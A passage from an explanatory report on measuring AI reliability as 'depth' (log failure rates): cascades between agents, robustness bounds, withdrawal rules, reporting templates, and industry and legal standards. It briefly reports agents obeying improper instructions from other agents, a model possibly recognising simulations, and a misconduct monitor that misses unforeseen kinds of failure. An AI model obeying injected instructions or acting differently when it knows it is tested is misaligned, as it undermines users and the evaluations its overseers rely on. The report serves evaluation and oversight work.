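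A test of single agents measures only original failures, so it overstates depth when failures spread between agents. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, one original failure leads to a total of 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), failures. If six agents read each piece of work and each has a 10 percent chance of copying a failure, m is 0.6 and the total is 2.5, which reduces depth by 0.4 units. At 15 percent, m is 0.9 and the total is 10, which reduces depth by a full unit. At 20 percent, m is 1.2 and the failure keeps spreading until no agents are left to copy it or somebody stops it.

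Vaid concludes that evaluations should let agents see the graded work of others. OpenAI has begun to test how its agents respond to messages from unknown agents. In a setup designed to tempt the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol followed improper instructions posted on a message board in 52 percent of runs, and Astra followed them in none. The system card says its measurements don't cover contact between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI has seen in internal tests.

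### Bounds over nearby distributions

A tester who expects the distribution to change can report the worst depth over all distributions close to the one she used. Statisticians call this distributional robustness. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) treats the tester's model as an approximation and considers a neighbourhood of models around it that should include the true one.

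The result then depends on how she measures closeness, and the averages in the earlier table are poor choices. The 2019 paper uses Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order α that can give more weight to the largest changes. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) had developed such bounds for quantities that depend mainly on rare events. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) used the same divergences to bound how much a rare-event probability can change when a model's parameters change slightly. Its bounds hold whatever method is used to estimate the probability.

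A basic version of the bound follows from Hölder's inequality. Let M be the average of (u(x)/b(x))^α over the base distribution, which is the quantity inside the Rényi divergence of order α. Then

d′ ≥ (1 − 1/α) × d − (1/α) × log₁₀ M

In the earlier shift, every scenario became 10 percent more or less common. A system at depth 6 then has a guaranteed depth of 3.0 at order 2, 5.4 at order 10 and 5.9 at order 100. As the order α grows, the bound approaches the 5.96 obtained from G.

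However, M at a high order depends almost entirely on the scenarios whose frequency rises most, and a sample of logs may contain none of them. The size of the neighbourhood is therefore the tester's judgement rather than a measurement.

She can avoid guessing by working backwards from the depth the application needs. Suppose she has measured depth 6 and the application needs depth 4. The system will still meet that requirement if every kind of failing scenario becomes fifty times as common and new kinds of scenario, all of which it fails, make up one use in 20,000. People who know the product can judge whether a larger change is plausible more easily than they can judge a divergence.

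### When to withdraw a score

The developer can also keep checking after release, and decide beforehand what result would make her withdraw the score. Suppose she claims depth 5 and reviews a million uses a day. If the claim is exactly right, she should see about ten failures a day. She could withdraw the score if she sees 19 or more in a day.

| True failure rate | Expected failures a day | Chance of reaching 19 |
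|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, as claimed | 10 | 0.7% |
| Twice as high | 20 | 62% |
| Three times as high | 30 | 99% |

Even a correct claim would fail this rule about once every 140 days, so she may want a higher limit or a rule that adds up evidence over time. The rule also assumes that failures are independent. If agents copy each other, a single outbreak could push failures over the limit one day and be gone the next, so she should count outbreaks as well as failures.

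Deep claims take much longer to check. At depth 7, a million uses a day would produce one expected failure every ten days, and checking only 1 percent of traffic would take almost three years, on average, to find one. For such claims, she should also monitor the inputs. If the system can tolerate up to a fiftyfold rise in some kind of scenario, she can withdraw the score when the rise reaches that limit, without waiting for failures. She can also withdraw it if a new kind of scenario exceeds its allowed share.

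All of this depends on the monitor recognising failures. On 21 real transcripts that people had labelled as severe, the monitor described in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* caught 97.6 percent over repeated runs. To simulate unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI then removed each category from the monitor's instructions in turn. The monitor still rated 95 percent of the severe cases at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at severity 3, the level that people mainly reviewed at the time. A withdrawal rule based on severity 3 would therefore miss most unforeseen kinds of failure. Users' complaints can reveal some of the failures the monitor misses. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) proposes using a reasoning model to find unknown failures from how people respond to them.

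### Retesting after a change

A new model, system prompt or tool can change how the system handles every scenario, and no bound on the distribution covers that. After such a change, the old score should lapse, and the new version needs its own test on recent traffic. Using only the latest weeks of traffic reduces drift, but it leaves fewer conversations and may miss seasonal uses, such as tax questions in spring.

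If a full retest after every small change is impractical, a direct comparison can show whether the new version is worse than the old one. Alcobaça and colleagues run the current agent and each candidate through the same simulator, and a candidate gets a live trial only if it meets a preset standard. OpenAI similarly compares one simulated model with another. An error cancels out of the ratio between the two failure rates if it affects both versions equally, but not if one version is better at recognising the simulation, as Astra may have been.

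The developer should also keep the old test usable. If OpenAI had run its old and new simulations side by side for one release, it could have checked its GPT-5.5 forecasts and seen how much of any later change in the score came from the model.

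## Writing the report and checking someone else's

A buyer can tell whether a score has lapsed only if the developer recorded what the score covered. Suppose a company advertises its travel assistant as "99.999 percent reliable." That is depth 5, but the buyer can't tell whether the company counted replies or whole bookings, which errors it counted, whose requests it tested or which version it ran. Without these details, she can't repeat the test, compare the assistant with a rival or tell when the figure goes out of date.

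### What to include

A usable report needs eleven entries. The right-hand column fills them in for the travel assistant.

| Entry | Travel assistant |
|---|---|
| System version | Model, system prompt and tools as of November 2, 2026 |
| Base distribution and its author | A million requests drawn at random from consumer logs for September and October; the company chose them |
| Exposure unit | One booking request, from the first message to a confirmed booking or a handover to staff |
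| Failure threshold | An error that costs the customer more than $500 |
| Grader accuracy | Caught 80 of 100 planted failures; people rechecked everything it flagged |
| Depth observed directly | 5.0 (ten failures in a million requests) |
| Depth estimated | 6.0 for errors above $5,000, by importance sampling |
| Depth extrapolated | 7.1 for errors above $50,000, from a fitted curve |
| Interval | 3.3 to 5.2 for errors above $500, including business customers and six months of change |
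| Excluded scenarios | Voice calls, languages other than English, deliberate attacks |
| Expiry condition | Six months, any change of version, any kind of request doubling its share, or new kinds passing one request in 50,000 |

A corrected version of the advertisement would be less flattering, but a buyer could check every part of it. It could read, "In a million requests from our consumer logs, the November 2 version made ten errors that cost a customer more than $500. That is a depth of 5.0 per request. For business customers over the next six months, the depth could be as low as 3.3. We did not test voice calls, other languages or attacks."

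She also needs to know what depth her own use requires. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes how to set such a requirement for a system that detects people on railway tracks. A risk analysis estimates how many people the trains will meet, and the safety requirement determines what share of them the system must detect in its expected operating environment. For example, if a network expects 100 people on its tracks each year and tolerates one missed detection in 10,000 years, the detector can miss only one person in a million, which is depth 6.

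Some of the entries in the table already appear in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable models. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report that describes the model versions, the uncertainties about how people will use them, and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the safety argument. They also attach at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Random samples help a reader understand the test, but at depth 5 the chance that five samples include a failure is one in 20,000. The travel company should therefore attach all ten failures as well.

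### Correcting an estimate of depth 5

If the buyer is a firm that makes 100,000 bookings a year and can tolerate ten serious errors, it needs depth 4. An assistant at depth 5 appears more than good enough, though four corrections could change that conclusion.

- *Grader error.* The grader caught 80 percent of the planted failures, so the ten it found probably represent 12.5.
- *Disputed distribution.* Group bookings made up one request in 1,000 in the company's logs but caused four of the ten failures. The buyer thinks that one in 50 of its own requests will be a group booking.
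- *Possible shift.* The expiry condition allows any kind of request to become twice as common. It also allows new kinds to reach one request in 50,000, and the assistant might fail on all of those.
- *Sampling error.* With ten observed failures, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 4.8 to 18.4 per million.

The table shows what each correction does by itself and what they do together, using the pessimistic end of each range.

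| Correction | Failures per million, this correction alone | Depth | Failures per million, all corrections so far | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Grader error | 12.5 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
| Disputed distribution | 86 | 4.1 | 107 | 4.0 |
| Possible shift | 40 | 4.4 | 235 | 3.6 |
| Sampling error | 18 | 4.7 | 547 | 3.3 |

The disputed distribution has the largest effect, at 0.9 units of depth. Sampling error reduces depth by only 0.3 units by itself, but by 0.4 at the end of the calculation. Group bookings cause 93 percent of the expected failures under the buyer's mix of requests, but the test included only four such failures. A million tests on the wrong mix can therefore leave the buyer with very little data about her own risk.

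The four corrections are unlikely to all reach their limits, so 3.3 is a cautious figure rather than a forecast. The planted failures may also have been easier to spot than real ones. If the grader catches only half of the real failures, the final depth falls by about another 0.2 units.

At depth 3.3, the buyer would face about 55 serious errors a year instead of the one the advertisement implies. Testing more requests from the consumer logs would barely help. Reading 1,000 of the buyer's past bookings would help more. They should contain about 20 group bookings if the buyer is right and about one if its mix matches the company's logs. If the mix matches, the cautious depth rises to 4.2, which is enough for this buyer.

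The company could test 10,000 group bookings, but if the buyer is right, it would probably see about 40 failures, and the cautious depth would rise only to 3.5. Sending group bookings to human staff would work better, because the cautious depth for the remaining requests would be 4.3.

### Plotting the whole curve

The company should also plot its full exceedance curve, with depth on the horizontal axis and the loss in dollars on the vertical axis, and mark three zones on the plot. Buyers can then choose their own thresholds, which matters because the ranking of two systems can reverse as the threshold rises.

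| Zone | Depth for the travel assistant | Evidence | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Up to 5 | At least ten directly sampled requests lie beyond each point | Solid line |
| Estimated | 5 to about 6.3 | Importance sampling | Dashed line, with a wider band around it |
| Extrapolated | Beyond about 6.3 | A curve fitted to the highest scores | Dotted lines, one for each plausible family of curves |

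The limit of ten requests is a convention, and at that limit the standard error is about 32 percent of the failure rate, or 0.14 units of depth. A second curve for the buyer's mix of requests would make the disputed distribution easy to see. If a salesperson said that the assistant has less than a one in ten million chance of making a $50,000 mistake, the buyer could see that this figure comes from the dotted part of the plot.

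### A reader's checks

The checks below go from faults visible in the headline to faults that take an appendix to find. A reader can stop at the first fault the developer can't explain.

| | Check | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version | The figure covers a product name, or combines results from several versions |
| 2 | Unit and failure threshold | A percentage with no "per", or the word "safe" with no definition of failure |
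| 3 | Depth against number of tests | A depth far beyond the sample size, with no method named |
| 4 | Independence | A count of responses but not of distinct prompts |
| 5 | Base distribution | "Diverse" or "challenging" prompts, with nothing on how often users send them |
| 6 | Choice of threshold | Results at only one threshold, and no record that the developer fixed it before the test |
| 7 | Grader | An agreement rate, but no separate rates for misses and false alarms |
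| 8 | Sampling of rare failures | A single proposal distribution and no direct tests to compare it with |
| 9 | Extrapolation | A single fitted curve, and no forecasts checked against deeper data |
| 10 | Interval | A range that covers only sampling error |
| 11 | Exclusions | Attacks, refusals or tool faults missing from the count, but not mentioned beside the headline figure |
| 12 | Expiry | No date or trigger, or a newer version already on sale |

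For the third check, the clean-run formula gives a depth of roughly the base-10 logarithm of the number of tests, minus 0.5. Ten thousand clean tests support depth 3.5, so a claim of depth 6 is sound only if another method supports the remaining 2.5.

Some probabilities are estimated without tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to estimate how often a group of attackers would succeed at one step of an attack with AI help. The model gives a most plausible value, a minimum and a maximum, each to two decimal places. Such estimates can be useful where no data exist, but the smallest value above zero they can express is 0.01, or depth 2. A reader who finds a much deeper figure built from them should ask which assumptions produced the extra depth.

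Borrowed data need the same scrutiny. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests modelling a new AI system with failure data from a similar older machine, plus a small probability ε of an extreme failure. Experts choose ε at first, and operators revise it as the system's own record grows. While that record is still short, if nearly all the serious failures in the model come from the ε term, the reported depth depends mostly on the experts' guess.

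### Where such numbers are binding

Several industries have made tail probabilities part of their rules.

| Rule | Unit | Highest permitted probability | Minimum depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, levels 1 to 4, for systems that act on demand | One demand | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 4 |
| IEC 61508, levels 1 to 4, for systems in continuous use | One hour | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million | 5 to 8 |
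| Large aircraft, failures that would cause a catastrophe | One flight hour | About 1 in a billion | 9 |
| European insurers, losses greater than their required capital | One year | 1 in 200 | 2.3 |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It has four grades, called safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, the level equals the minimum depth per demand. Engineers calculate the failure rate from records of how often valves, sensors and circuits break, and operators retest the equipment at set intervals. Software doesn't wear out, so for software the standard mostly prescribes stricter development methods at higher levels instead of relying on a measured failure rate.

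Aircraft makers also calculate their figure, because nobody can test a design for billions of hours. They combine the failure rates of components and show how backup systems cover for failed ones. Besides the probability, authorities require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example: an aircraft must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. Authorities can refuse to certify a design that doesn't comply and ground one that proves dangerous.

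Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its losses over the next year with 99.5 percent probability. Nobody can check this tail quantile directly either. But an insurer needs supervisors' approval to replace the standard formula with its own risk model, and must use that model in running its business. An insurer that falls below the requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital. Underestimating the risk lets an insurer hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to examine the model closely.

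A target isn't evidence that anyone has met it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* puts NASA's limit at a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but the failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 in 100.

In each of these industries, someone outside the company sets the number and can penalize the company for missing it. Engineers or actuaries also have a model that links the number to things they can measure, and later accidents or claims show whether the model was wrong. AI developers have little of this. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a forum post by a physicist who worked at an engineering firm, explains that such engineers start out knowing exactly what a device should do, what conditions it will meet, and how the tolerances of its parts determine its performance. A language model has no parts with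 known failure rates, users can ask it for almost anything, and its developer may replace it within months. Regulators also haven't decided how many failures the public should tolerate.

Some narrow uses of AI come closer to meeting these conditions. The travel assistant has a defined task, losses that can be measured in dollars, and a record of complaints. A contract could set a maximum failure rate and make the company pay for failures beyond it, without anyone having to understand the model's internals.

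### What developers report and what the law requires

OpenAI's 2026 system cards include much of the information needed for a depth claim. Readers can use the severe flags in the GPT-6 Astra card to calculate a depth per coding task, and the monitor's test results in the GPT-5.5 card to judge how many failures the monitor might miss.

These figures cover misconduct in routine work. Touzet and colleagues found in December 2025 that published estimates for catastrophic harm were largely limited to what models can do. They argue that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, because it doesn't show how likely or how severe the harm would be. The engineer writing for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safety measures.

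American state laws don't require a depth claim. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), makes large developers publish a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The law defines catastrophic harm as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. That definition sets the failure threshold for a depth claim but not the depth, because the risk of such an incident only has to be "foreseeable and material", with no probability attached.

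The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and doesn't require a probability either. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York will begin enforcement in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

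Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published an unsupported depth for such a risk could therefore be breaking the law. New York can also penalise developers for breaching their own frameworks. If a developer promised a maximum failure rate in its framework, the state could enforce it, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to leave the number out.

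Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that an Illinois act signed in July requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework, but can't hold the developer to a failure rate the framework doesn't include.

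The EU code comes closest to requiring a number. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this part of the code a major advance on current practice and describes it as quantifying both. But the code also allows qualitative estimates, and one of its examples is "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". A developer can therefore comply without giving a figure that anyone could later prove wrong. The code does require a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for later changes, much like the corrections to the travel assistant's depth.

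### Would a required number help?

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, favour quantified thresholds because numbers let officials compare very different risks and see which step on the way to harm most needs a safeguard. Numbers can also come with a stated level of confidence, and analysts can check them against later incidents and improve the risk model. In one system they propose, developers would estimate the risks, independent experts would audit the estimates, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. The engineer writing for MIRI wants companies to publish the risk they are accepting on everyone's behalf and to explain why they are confident in the figure.

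The forum post on high-reliability engineering gives reasons to distrust such figures for advanced AI. Its author accepts that developers could make a language model 99.99 percent reliable at a specific task in a specific situation, but compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track even though it might nearly always fail at high speed in cold rain. The author expects an AI that runs companies and invents new technologies to face conditions so different from any safe test that only a deep understanding of the system could justify confidence in it. A commenter replies that high reliability on narrow tasks would still be a large part of the solution.

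Supporters of quantification share some of these worries. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones, and that a calculation is only as good as its assumptions. Their example is a model that treats phishing attacks as independent events. Real attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so the model underestimates their chance of eventually succeeding. They also cite Wisakanto and colleagues, who prefer broad probability bands for new and rare dangers with little historical data.

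If a safety case depends on 20 independent claims, each 99 percent likely to be true, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one is false. A developer who derived a one-in-a-million risk from those claims would report far more precision than the argument supports.

Broad bands may satisfy much of what both sides want, and whole units of depth are a natural choice. The safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 are already one unit wide. The company selling the travel assistant could report "between depth 3 and depth 5", which a buyer can use and later check. Reporting "99.999 percent" suggests knowledge that the company doesn't have.

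Regulators could start with failures that are common enough to count. Suppose a regulator required an agent to keep severely misaligned actions to fewer than one in 10,000 coding tasks. A replay the size of Astra's, with 54,218 tasks, could confirm this with 95 percent confidence if the tasks were independent and no more than one involved such an action. Astra had 34 flagged runs, so it would have missed the standard unless reviewers dismissed nearly all of them as false alarms.

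Nobody can run a comparable test for catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probabilities with pass/fail requirements for the worst events. They recommend the same approach for AI, but note that developers can't yet give firm guarantees about systems they understand so poorly. They therefore call for research into AI that engineers can prove is safe.
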